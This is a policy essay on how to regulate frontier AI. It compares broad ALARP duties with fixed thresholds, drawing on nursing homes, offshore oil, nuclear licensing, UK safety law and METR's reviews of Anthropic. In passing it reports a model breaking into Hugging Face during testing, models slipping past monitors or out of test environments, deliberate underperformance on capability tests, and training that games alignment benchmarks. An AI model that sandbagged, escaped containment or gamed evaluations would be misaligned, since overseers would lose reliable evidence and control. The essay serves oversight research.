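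Precise rules also make it easier for companies to satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI regulation, gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly during it, then pollute more on the road. If a law named a particular safety test for AI models, a developer could train its model to do well on that test without making it much safer.

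### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

A study of nursing-home inspectors suggests that precise rules are not applied more consistently than broad standards, even though consistency would seem to be the clearest advantage of rules. In 1987 Australia began judging its nursing homes against 31 very broad standards, which included respecting residents' dignity and providing a "homelike environment". Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit in *The Politics of Legalism* that they were at first embarrassed by these standards and assumed no two inspectors would apply them the same way.

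To find out, they sent an experienced nurse into 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit. Each then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The nurse and the team gave the same rating on the homelike environment standard in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they compared notes. Their total scores for each home had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

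American inspectors worked with far more detailed law. By 1986 there were over 500 federal requirements for nursing homes, and with state regulations added, most inspectors had more than a thousand to check. Braithwaite and Braithwaite collected three earlier studies in which two teams inspected the same American homes:

| Place | Homes | Gap between visits | Agreement on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
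| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of the violations that either found |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team also cited 25% of the regulations the first team had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the violations that either found |

They blame the number of requirements. Nobody can check a thousand regulations in one visit, so American inspectors relied on a few familiar ones and marked the rest as "met", often without discussing them. One team passed a home on every dietary regulation because its food problems were so serious that a specialist would have to come back and deal with them. When inspectors did find a problem, they could often choose whether to cite it under one regulation, three or none, so the extra detail gave them more discretion. Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards and had to give the home's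 managers reasons for each rating.

The gap between the two countries is probably smaller than it looks, because their figures measure agreement differently. Suppose two American teams check a home against 500 regulations and each cites 20 violations, 5 of which are the same. They agree on 5 of the 35 violations that either team found, or 14%. The Australian measure also counts the 465 regulations that both teams found the home had met, which raises agreement to 470 out of 500, or 94%. The time between visits matters too, since American teams agreed much more often when they visited together.

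The Australian result doesn't depend on this comparison. Inspectors there agreed about failures as often as they agreed about passes, so broad standards don't have to produce arbitrary decisions. But all the samples were small, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that inspectors from different Australian states would agree less. They also conceded that their claim about the two countries "may simply not be true".

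They also distinguish consistency from accuracy, since a ruler that is an inch too long is consistently wrong. Australian inspectors consistently missed some problems that took more investigation to find. American inspectors had to watch staff giving out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more.

Nursing home inspectors also have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. Most of them can recognize a good home, they can ask the residents, and 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. Two AI inspectors deciding whether a model was "safe" would have no comparable experience to draw on, and might agree only because both had accepted the developer's account. The study supports keeping the list of requirements short and making inspectors explain their decisions to each other and to the company. It gives weaker support for vague wording in a field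 where people don't yet agree on what counts as good.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

In July 1988 a gas leak and a series of explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended replacing much of the detailed law on offshore safety with goal-setting duties. Britain followed this advice in the early 1990s, and each operator now has to submit a safety case.

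The United States kept to detailed regulations. Its offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also tried for years to require companies to have complete safety management systems, but the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, resisted. The requirement came in September 2010, almost two decades after its British counterpart. By then the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing more than four million barrels of oil.

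The American regulations were detailed but had critical gaps. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the government had no meaningful rules on the cement that seals a well or on the pressure test that shows whether the seal is holding. The contractor, Halliburton, supplied cement that had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. Under a duty like Britain's, the companies would have needed a good reason to use it, even without a specific rule about cement.

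The rules were also open to industry pressure, because the regulator had adopted many of them from the Petroleum Institute. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which nearly every company could already meet. Fixed rules may protect inspectors from lobbying, but companies that can influence the rules have less need to lobby inspectors.

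BP, which operated the well, had serious safety failures in Britain despite the country's goal-setting law. In 2000 its refinery and chemical complex at Grangemouth, in Scotland, had three potentially fatal accidents within two weeks, and HSE concluded that BP had not controlled its operations as well as the law required. In 2003 a corroded pipe on one of its North Sea platforms burst and flooded the platform with gas, which happened not to ignite. BP admitted breaking the law and paid a $290,000 fine.

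#### What accident rates can show

Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate per hour worked of those in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. The ratio varies by source; Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* puts it at nearly four using oil producers' figures, five using drilling contractors' figures, and eight using national regulators' figures for 2007 to 2009 only.

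Even the smallest of these ratios is large, and differences between companies would hardly explain it, since many of the same companies operate across the regions. But the regions also differ in their weather, equipment and trade union strength, and European countries may have funded their regulators better, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to goal-setting law. Comparing Britain before and after the change in its law would help, although the deaths on Piper Alpha would dominate any average for the earlier period.

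Injury figures are even less useful. The United States had the highest reported death rate among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, probably because companies weren't reporting many injuries.

A low death rate in ordinary work is also a poor guide to the risk of disaster. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board had criticised BP, Transocean (the rig's owner) and American regulators for judging offshore safety largely by routine accidents such as falls and dropped objects. A few months before the blowout, BP stated in its sustainability review for 2009 that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% in ten years.

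A better measure would be the number of events that can lead to a disaster, such as the 79 losses of well control that companies in the Gulf reported between 1996 and 2009. The equivalent for AI might be how often models get past a monitor or out of a test environment. A regulator that counted everyday complaints about chatbots would learn little about whether its law was preventing catastrophes.

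The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recommended both kinds of law. It wanted stricter detailed rules, including on well design, and a safety case for each high-risk operation, similar to those in the North Sea.

### When AI law should become more specific

Schuett and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the paper on risk thresholds, reached a similar view about AI. They treat principles and rules as two ends of a scale, and think lawmakers should choose a point on it for each requirement. The right point depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what would reduce it, how much companies need certainty, and how far companies' interests match the public's.

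Legislation is slow to amend, so an Act should usually stay general and leave the detail to a regulator or a technical standards body. But whoever writes the detail needs enough expertise to get it right, and in 2024 most of that expertise was inside AI companies.

The paper applied these questions to nine safety practices and concluded that the law on most of them should stay fairly abstract for now. It recommended that governments start with high-level principles, watch closely how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. It suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The law should become more specific as good practices emerge and regulators learn more. For instance, officials could already list the information that developers must report about their models.

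Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice and accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. They assume, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent new safeguards, that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can design them, and that a few rich companies can cope with some legal uncertainty. They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, but they think this could support either approach. A developer that wants to do as little as possible can interpret a principle in its own favour or exploit gaps in a rule.

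One of their sample principles is that developers should reduce risks "to an acceptable level". This is broad, but it still lets a developer stop once it has reached that level. A government could therefore follow all of their advice and end up with threshold compliance unless it added a continuing duty to reduce risk.

The European code and the later Californian and New York laws fit the paper's advice about reporting. But none of them places inspectors in developers' offices, and without close oversight, compliance with a broad principle is largely voluntary.

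Nuclear regulation offers some support for the idea that law should become more specific as an industry matures. Fingleton's presumption that very low risks are ALARP and the NRC's graded steps would both replace some judgment with numbers, after decades of experience with the hazard. But the United States has also moved in the opposite direction, and the direction seems to depend on what has gone wrong most recently. Its nuclear regulator began with detailed rules and, according to Schuett and colleagues, relied more on principles from the 1990s because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

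Some parts of frontier AI are probably ready for precise rules now. A regulator can describe and check what is involved in reporting serious incidents, submitting a safety case before release and protecting model weights. Methods for monitoring models still change too quickly for this. OpenAI made its most expensive monitoring system compulsory only in 2026, so a rule written a year earlier would have left it out.

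### A broad duty with codes of practice

Britain combines the two approaches by putting approved codes of practice under the general duty. A code gives most companies clear instructions, but a company with a better method can use that instead, provided it could show in court that it had still complied with the law.

An AI code might call for a test like Anthropic's jailbreak bounty before a developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities. A developer that had found a faster way to test its safeguards could use that instead, but running out of time before a launch would not justify skipping the test.

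In the European Union, by contrast, regulators presume that a company has complied with the law if it follows some technical standards. This "presumption of conformity" rewards companies for following the standards, whereas the British rule mainly disadvantages those that don't. Under a strong presumption, a developer that had met every item in a code could ignore a cheap safeguard that the code's drafters hadn't thought of, so the code would become another threshold.

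Companies will want some protection of this kind, and it is reasonable to give it on the specific points a code covers. But a code can fall behind what people know. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, the employer could rely on a 1972 noise code for conditions in its factory as late as 1989.

A 17-year-old code would be worthless for AI, and a two-year-old one might be too. A regulator could make each code expire after a year unless renewed, and could state in the code that following it doesn't excuse a developer from adopting other safeguards that are plainly worth their cost. The regulator should also write the code itself, after hearing from developers, so that the industry doesn't set its own minimum as the Petroleum Institute did.

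The codes would also have to stay short. American nursing-home law grew to over a thousand requirements because companies, consumer groups and lawyers each had good reasons to ask for more detail. AI developers and their critics will probably do the same, and good practice tends to become rules even when nobody asks for it.

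## Can a regulator enforce the duty against companies that know more than it does?

To enforce ALARP, an inspector has to find out what else a company could have done and what it would have cost, and the people who know work for the company. OpenAI's engineers could work out that monitoring every token would take about 20% more computation, but an official would have had to ask them, and might not have known such a system was possible. A company that wants to avoid an expensive safeguard can say it wouldn't work, or never look into it.

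A regulator seems to need less of this information to enforce a threshold, since it only has to know which side of the threshold the company is on. British law deals with the harder task of enforcing an ALARP duty partly by making the company explain how it has met the duty.

### Who has to prove what

When a company is prosecuted for failing to do what was reasonably practicable, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act requires it to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable. HSE's enforcement guidance, *Proving the offence*, calls this a "reverse burden", because the prosecution normally has to prove the facts beyond reasonable doubt. The company faces a lower standard of proof, since it only has to show that its account is more likely to be true than not.

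If a jury concludes that there is a 60% chance that a missing safeguard was reasonably practicable, it would normally have to acquit, because it isn't sure. Under section 40 it has to convict, because the company hasn't shown that the safeguard was probably not reasonably practicable.

The Court of Appeal considered whether this was fair in *R v Davies*, a case in which a reversing digger had crushed a plant hire firm's subcontractor. The court accepted that section 40 makes "some inroad into the presumption of innocence", but thought this was justified because Davies had chosen to run a business in a regulated field and knew the facts he needed for his defence. It added that in the most complicated cases, the defendant might be the only one with the relevant expertise.

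In *R v AH Ltd* (2021), lawyers for a nursing home tried to overturn *Davies* after a resident died of burns from a scalding bath. They argued that HSE now has ample powers to investigate, that both sides call expert witnesses in almost every such case, and that a director could go to prison even though the jury had doubts. They also pointed out that prosecutors have to prove every element of dangerous driving, which also kills people. Lord Justice Bean refused permission to appeal, mainly because the House of Lords had already approved *Davies*.

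The nursing home's argument about experts was fair in a case about a bath, because plenty of plumbers understand the valve that limits a tap's temperature and a prosecutor can hire one. The argument would be much weaker for a frontier AI developer, because most people who know which safeguards would be workable for its models work for the company or one of its few rivals. The court's reasons in *Davies* therefore apply better to AI than to most of the workplaces the Act covers.

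#### R v Chargot

The House of Lords approved *Davies* in a case about a dumper truck accident. Shaun Riley was driving the truck at a construction site in 2003 when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established the precise cause, according to *R v Chargot*, an account of the case by the law firm CMS. The employer argued that prosecutors had to identify what it had done wrong.

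The House of Lords disagreed. The law report of *R v Chargot* (2008) records that the prosecution only has to prove a risk of injury arising from the state of affairs at work, and doesn't have to identify or prove specific failures. The employer must then show that it did everything reasonably practicable.

A prosecutor who didn't understand a developer's training process could therefore still bring a case. But the risk has to be real, not fanciful or hypothetical, and in *Chargot* the accident was enough to prove that. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during testing, which similarly proved that a badly contained model could attack other companies. The break-in didn't prove that the same model might cause thousands of deaths, and a developer would call that risk hypothetical. The rule in *Chargot* would therefore help a prosecutor least with a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

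Section 40 also can't supply missing evidence, because it only determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. If a developer's engineers testify that a safeguard would have ruined the product, and nobody outside the company can contradict them, the jury may well find their claim more likely true than not and acquit.

### Notices, fines and fees

Inspectors can act without going to court first. An improvement notice gives a company a deadline to fix a breach of the law. A prohibition notice stops an activity, at once if necessary, when the inspector believes it involves a risk of serious personal injury, even if the company has broken no law. Ignoring either notice is a crime, though a company can appeal to an employment tribunal.

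HSE inspectors served a prohibition notice on Chevron in 2013 because they thought the corroded metal stairs to the helicopter deck of a North Sea platform might give way. Chevron removed the metalwork, had it tested, and found it was strong enough. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the tribunal could take the test into account and cancel the notice, although the inspectors couldn't have known the result when they served it.

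The notice did get the stairs tested, even if the outcome could be seen as a defeat for the inspectors. They acted on what they could see, which gave Chevron a good reason to produce better evidence. An AI inspector could use a notice in the same way when a developer's monitoring seemed inadequate, but would need to know enough to suspect a problem.

Fines in Britain depend on the size of the company. Under the sentencing guideline that took effect in 2016, the usual range for the worst offences by an organisation with a turnover of £50 million or more is £2.6 million to £10 million. Courts can go higher for a very large company. Even so, the fine may be small compared with the money saved. If a company saves £40 million by leaving out a safeguard, and has a 1 in 10 chance of being caught and convicted, then a fine has to be over £400 million before breaking the law costs more than obeying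 it:

£40 million ÷ 0.1 = £400 million

If the chance of conviction is 10%, a £10 million fine amounts to an expected fine of only £1 million. The less a regulator knows, the lower the chance of conviction and the bigger the fine has to be to deter a company. Damage to the company's reputation and the threat of prison for its directors help to deter it when the expected fine is too small.

Since 2012, HSE has also charged companies for its inspectors' time when it finds them in material breach of the law, initially at £124 an hour. Martin Temple, who reviewed HSE for the government in 2014, worried that linking the regulator's income to the breaches it found would damage its reputation for impartiality. ONR avoids this problem by recovering most of its costs from the companies it regulates, whether or not they have broken the law.

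All of this depends on having enough inspectors. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, an Interior Department review found that the American regulator had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or one for every 54, compared with one for every five on the Pacific coast. The US Government Accountability Office later found that the department struggled to hire and keep engineers and inspectors, partly because oil companies paid more. In Britain, trade unions say HSE's government funding fell by nearly half during the 2010s. The British duty covers nearly every employer, so it is bound to go unenforced in most workplaces most of the time.

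### The nuclear site licence

Nuclear power stations are too dangerous to leave to occasional inspection, so nobody can build or run one in Britain without a site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence. Under these conditions, ONR can require an operator to get its consent before taking certain steps, such as bringing a new reactor into use, and can order the operator to shut a plant down.

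The licence changes who suffers when the regulator doesn't understand something. In a prosecution, gaps in the evidence delay the case or help the accused. An operator that wants consent to start a reactor loses money every day until it answers the inspectors' questions, so it has a strong reason to answer them well.

The company also has a reason to agree to things it shouldn't have to do when giving in is cheaper than waiting, as in the disputes over the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The regulator relies largely on the operator's safety case for what it knows about the plant. If the safety case is bad and the inspectors don't notice, the licence gives everyone false confidence.

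### Safety cases as paperwork

An RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct that had been a danger for decades. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

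*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, so they treated the work as a formality. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer. Neither the ministry nor QinetiQ checked the work properly. The safety case should have revealed the danger from the duct, but its assessment of the fire risk there was badly wrong.

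Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that even careful authors who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Safety engineers have traditionally done better by trying to show that a system is *unsafe*. She also pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases work.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accept that there is little evidence that safety cases work, but reply that such evidence would be hard to produce for any method of preventing rare accidents, and that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. A reviewer is supposed to presume that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, and a step-by-step argument is easier to challenge than a set of test results. This is a good answer if the reviewer is competent and has time,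 but the Nimrod safety case failed even though it had reviewers.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", partly because he thought the old name implied that the system was safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the ministry considered and rejected this change. They belong to a York research group that specialises in safety-critical systems, and they defend safety cases but criticise how AI researchers have adapted them.

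Their main complaint is that safety cases proposed for frontier AI mostly start when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because tests didn't find anything wrong. They think a safety case should begin before anyone builds the system, and record how each design decision reduced the risk. They observe that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. A developer that starts at the end may produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that serves only to approve a decision already made.

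An ALARP duty gives another reason to start early, since many of the cheapest safeguards are available only during training. It would also change what a safety case has to contain. The sample objective in Buhl and colleagues' paper is that a model should have less than a 1 in 10 million chance a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A developer could prove that without mentioning the safeguards it had left out. Under ALARP, it would also have to list the safeguards it had considered, the cost of each, and its reasons for rejecting any it rejected. An inspector who couldn't judge the risk estimate might still be able to judge some of those reasons, or notice that a safeguard used by a rival was missing from the list.

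### What AI regulators can demand

No AI regulator has powers like ONR's. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest.

| Body | Staff | Access to models | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | Can demand documents and test models itself | Can require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | By agreement with developers | None |
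| California | No dedicated inspectorate | Receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Attorney General can seek fines |
| New York, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Will receive incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney General can seek fines |

The AI Office could use its powers over developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026. It can order a developer to add safeguards if an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Such an order resembles an improvement notice, but it reverses the British burden of proof, because the Commission must substantiate its concern before the developer has to justify anything.

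The British institute, by contrast, has some of the strongest technical staff of any government body, and companies let it test their models. But it can't compel them to show it anything, and it can't stop a release.

The maximum fines vary greatly. The table compares them with OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue (about $13 billion) and the 2024 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet (about $350 billion). OpenAI's revenue has probably grown a good deal since 2025.

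| Maximum fine | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $390 million | $10.5 billion |
| California: $1 million per violation | 40 minutes of revenue | 90 seconds of revenue |
| New York: $3 million for a repeat violation | 2 hours of revenue | 4.5 minutes of revenue |

The European fine is large enough to influence a big company's decisions even if the chance of being caught is fairly low. The American fines are too small for that, although a developer that broke the law repeatedly could face several. A public finding that a developer had lied about safety might also harm it more than the fine.

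Even these state powers may not last, because Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who thinks the bill would also set an "enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model. With a nuclear licence, by contrast, the operator has to clear the bar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the bill better and pointed to its early support for the Californian law.

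Calvin also complains that the separate document Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on the internal use of its models. Amodei defends the document as necessary for flexibility. But Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models more likely to come from its own use of them than from customers' use. If Calvin is right about the document, a court could enforce less against Anthropic's internal use, even though the company considers it the more likely source of this harm.

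Governments also have to hire people whom AI companies want. The UK institute has advertised most of its technical posts at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, which is very high for the civil service. Anthropic has advertised research posts at more than $300,000, plus shares. Some people will take the lower salary because they think the work matters, as many ONR inspectors presumably do, but relying on that to staff a whole inspectorate is risky.

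### METR at Anthropic

The best evidence of what outsiders can check comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's models and risk reports several times in 2026. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to show the model's limits, and METR (2026) wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. For its September review of Mythos 5.1, METR had ten working days of access and relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) noted that Anthropic could review and edit its summary.

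In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, without inspecting Anthropic's systems, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither and asked only for small changes.

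Anthropic had concluded in a report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The METR reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

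This is a pass with reservations under threshold compliance, because the risk was probably low, but it would be a worse result under ALARP. Anthropic can take little credit for a risk that is low because its models can't yet do much damage, and that will change as they improve. It would also have to explain weak monitoring, whatever the overall risk. But METR was reviewing a claim about the level of risk, so it had no particular reason to examine which safeguards Anthropic might have added and what each would have cost.

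Anthropic didn't always know about its own safety failures either. Its risk report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary. The report also disclosed a case in which unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes. Outsiders learned of both because Anthropic told them. If a regulator prosecuted every disclosed failure, companies would soon disclose fewer.

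These failures suggest that ALARP could sometimes be easier to enforce than a threshold. An inspector doesn't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to ask why nobody was monitoring those agents, or what it would have cost to do so. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can be harder. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR couldn't be sure, even though it had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and much other confidential data.

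#### Embedded evaluators

METR had better access by then because Anthropic had changed its policy. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and called on other companies to do the same. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis.

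Anthropic can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report under the new terms to deal with AI's role in the company's research, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say when they relied on redacted evidence, but readers can't check them.

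Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of them from auditing Anthropic.

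METR's lack of authority is the most serious of these points. Bank supervisors also keep most of what they learn secret, but they can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can only publish, so redactions weaken its only form of pressure. An HSE inspector has a legal right to enter a workplace and investigate, and so doesn't depend on the company's goodwill for future access.

A government inspector with the same access would still face METR's scientific problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people are planning to audit companies' safety claims before anyone has settled how to test them. For example, developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that other researchers can develop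 the missing methods.

### Which British devices could AI law copy?

The reverse burden of proof would cost the least to copy, because it needs a change in the law but no new inspectorate. A developer would have to show that a missing safeguard wasn't reasonably practicable, which in practice would mean keeping records of the safeguards it considered. The objection that people could be convicted while doubts about their guilt remain is weaker if the penalty is a fine on the company. In the United States, a civil penalty would also avoid most of the constitutional problems with making a criminal defendant prove innocence.

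Applying *Chargot* to AI would require a definition of risk that includes near misses. A legislature could require a developer to justify its precautions whenever a model escapes from a test environment or a monitor fails for a month. The regulator would have to know about these events, so the law should require developers to report them and should protect employees who do. It should also treat a company that reports its own failure more leniently than one that hides it.

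To use notices, a regulator needs inspectors who have a right of entry and know enough to recognise a problem. For instance, an inspector could order a developer to stop using a model internally until monitoring was working, and the developer could then produce evidence that the order was unnecessary, as Chevron did. The regulator would also need access to the developer's logs to check that it had stopped using the model.

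Europe already has fines that grow with turnover. The American states could adopt them with a small change in wording, though companies would resist.

A levy on every frontier developer could pay for the inspectors without rewarding the regulator for finding breaches. Suppose a country hired 100 inspectors at £200,000 a year each and spent the same amount again on computing and support. The total would be £40 million a year (about $52 million), or 0.4% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue alone. Civil service pay scales are therefore a bigger obstacle than funding.

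Licensing would be the biggest change. A developer would need consent before using a new model widely inside the company, and again before releasing it. This would give the developer a strong reason to explain its safeguards quickly and clearly. But the regulator would have to decide within weeks, since a model can be out of date in a year. It would also need testing methods that METR doesn't yet have, even with better access than any government has used so far. If a government introduced licences before it had competent reviewers, its reviewers would probably approve any well-written application. It would do better to begin by putting the burden of proof on developers, requiring incident reports and placing a small permanent team of inspectors inside each company. It could then require consent once the inspectors could say what they would refuse.

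## Can cost be weighed against risk when the harm could be global?

A developer that has to explain why it left out a safeguard will often say the safeguard costs too much. In HSE's chemical plant example, an inspector can check that claim with a short calculation, because an explosion would kill 20 people and engineers can roughly estimate how often such plants explode. But a frontier model might conceivably kill everyone, and nobody knows how likely that is.

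### The price of eight billion lives

The £1,336,800 that HSE used for each death at the chemical plant is a 2003 figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives the cost of a fatal injury for general cost-benefit analysis as £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Three-quarters of that is the human cost, and the rest is financial, such as lost output. The employer typically bears £111,200, about 5% of the total.

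Suppose a safeguard reduces the chance that an AI system kills all 8 billion people in a given year by one in a million. Its benefit is:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × £2,264,000 = £18.1 billion a year

With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £181 billion (about $235 billion) a year on it, or 18 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

The £18.1 billion isn't absurd in itself. It comes to £2.26 a year for each person on Earth, which many people would gladly pay for that much extra safety, though it applies a British value to people who are mostly much poorer. The difficulty is the "one in a million", which I have simply assumed. Other assumptions give very different answers:

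| Cut in the yearly chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths prevented a year | Benefit a year | Required spending at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | £18.1 trillion | £181 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | £18.1 billion | £181 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | £18.1 million | £181 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 | £18,100 | £181,000 |

The first row requires more than the whole world produces in a year, and the last would barely pay for one engineer.

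Uncertainty about how much a safeguard reduces the risk matters far more than uncertainty about the other inputs. HSE's two values for a life differ by a factor of less than two, and the disproportion factor runs from about 1 to 10. Accountants might disagree about the cost of a safeguard by a factor of two or three. But two sensible people could give estimates of the risk reduction that differ by a factor of a million, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Sensitivity analysis would show how widely the results vary but wouldn't narrow the range.

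One can get more out of the calculation by running it backwards. Suppose a monitoring system costs £500 million a year (an invented figure). At a factor of 10, the developer could refuse it only if it cut the yearly chance of killing everyone by less than:

£500 million ÷ (10 × 8 billion × £2,264,000) = 0.0000000028, or about 1 in 360 million

Neither the developer nor the regulator could prove whether a monitoring system achieves more or less than this, so the decision would depend on who has the burden of proof. Under a rule like section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, that burden would fall on the developer, which would therefore have to pay for the system.

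### Infinite harm

Feakins and colleagues recognise part of this problem in their paper on safety cases. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases the problem because a developer may release the model once the cost of reducing the risk further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

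If the severity were infinite, ALARP wouldn't help. Any reduction in risk, however small, would have an infinite benefit, so no cost could be disproportionate to it and the developer could never stop adding safeguards. The developer couldn't use ALARP to set priorities either, since a safeguard that halved the risk and one that cut it by a billionth would both be infinitely valuable.

Putting a finite price on the catastrophe, as in the table, lets the developer stop spending on safety at some point. But that point then depends mainly on the price, with little contribution from ALARP, and the developer still needs a probability of catastrophe to find it.

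On a more useful reading of their suggestion, ALARP requires a developer to judge what the next safeguard would add, without having to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm and decide whether the total is acceptable. If its engineers can find no other measure that would make the model safer, they have nothing left to weigh, however bad the catastrophe would be.

That still wouldn't entitle the developer to release the model in Britain, because the model's risk could remain above the tolerability framework's upper limit. For a global catastrophe, that limit is lower than any developer could show it had met. Their short passage on ALARP doesn't mention the limit.

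### How confident is anyone?

Developers might reply that they don't need a probability, because they test their models and add safeguards when the tests find something dangerous. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that this approach assumes far more knowledge than anyone has. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though in their own names, and they believe superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster. They reviewed five company frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions they read.

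A test shows the least that a model can do. A user may later find a better way to prompt it, or the model may have deliberately performed badly, so a poor score doesn't establish that the capability is missing. Developers also test only for the dangers they have thought of. In its framework, Google DeepMind looked for the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause a given harm, but Collman and colleagues point out that there may be several routes to the same harm. A model might help to create a pathogen through detailed knowledge of biology, an ability to learn any skill quickly, or great skill at planning and delegating. A developer that tested only for the first could miss the other two.

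None of the five frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place, or described a process for estimating the chance that its tests had missed something. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers for both, as NASA does for the chance of catastrophic failure, even if the numbers are guesses. They expect people to dispute the numbers and say this is "to some extent, the whole point", because critics would then have something definite to argue with.

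That is a good reason to publish a guess, but a weaker reason to use it in a cost test, where a thousandfold error changes the required spending by the same factor. They don't propose this use, because they expect an honest estimate to be high enough to stop the work altogether.

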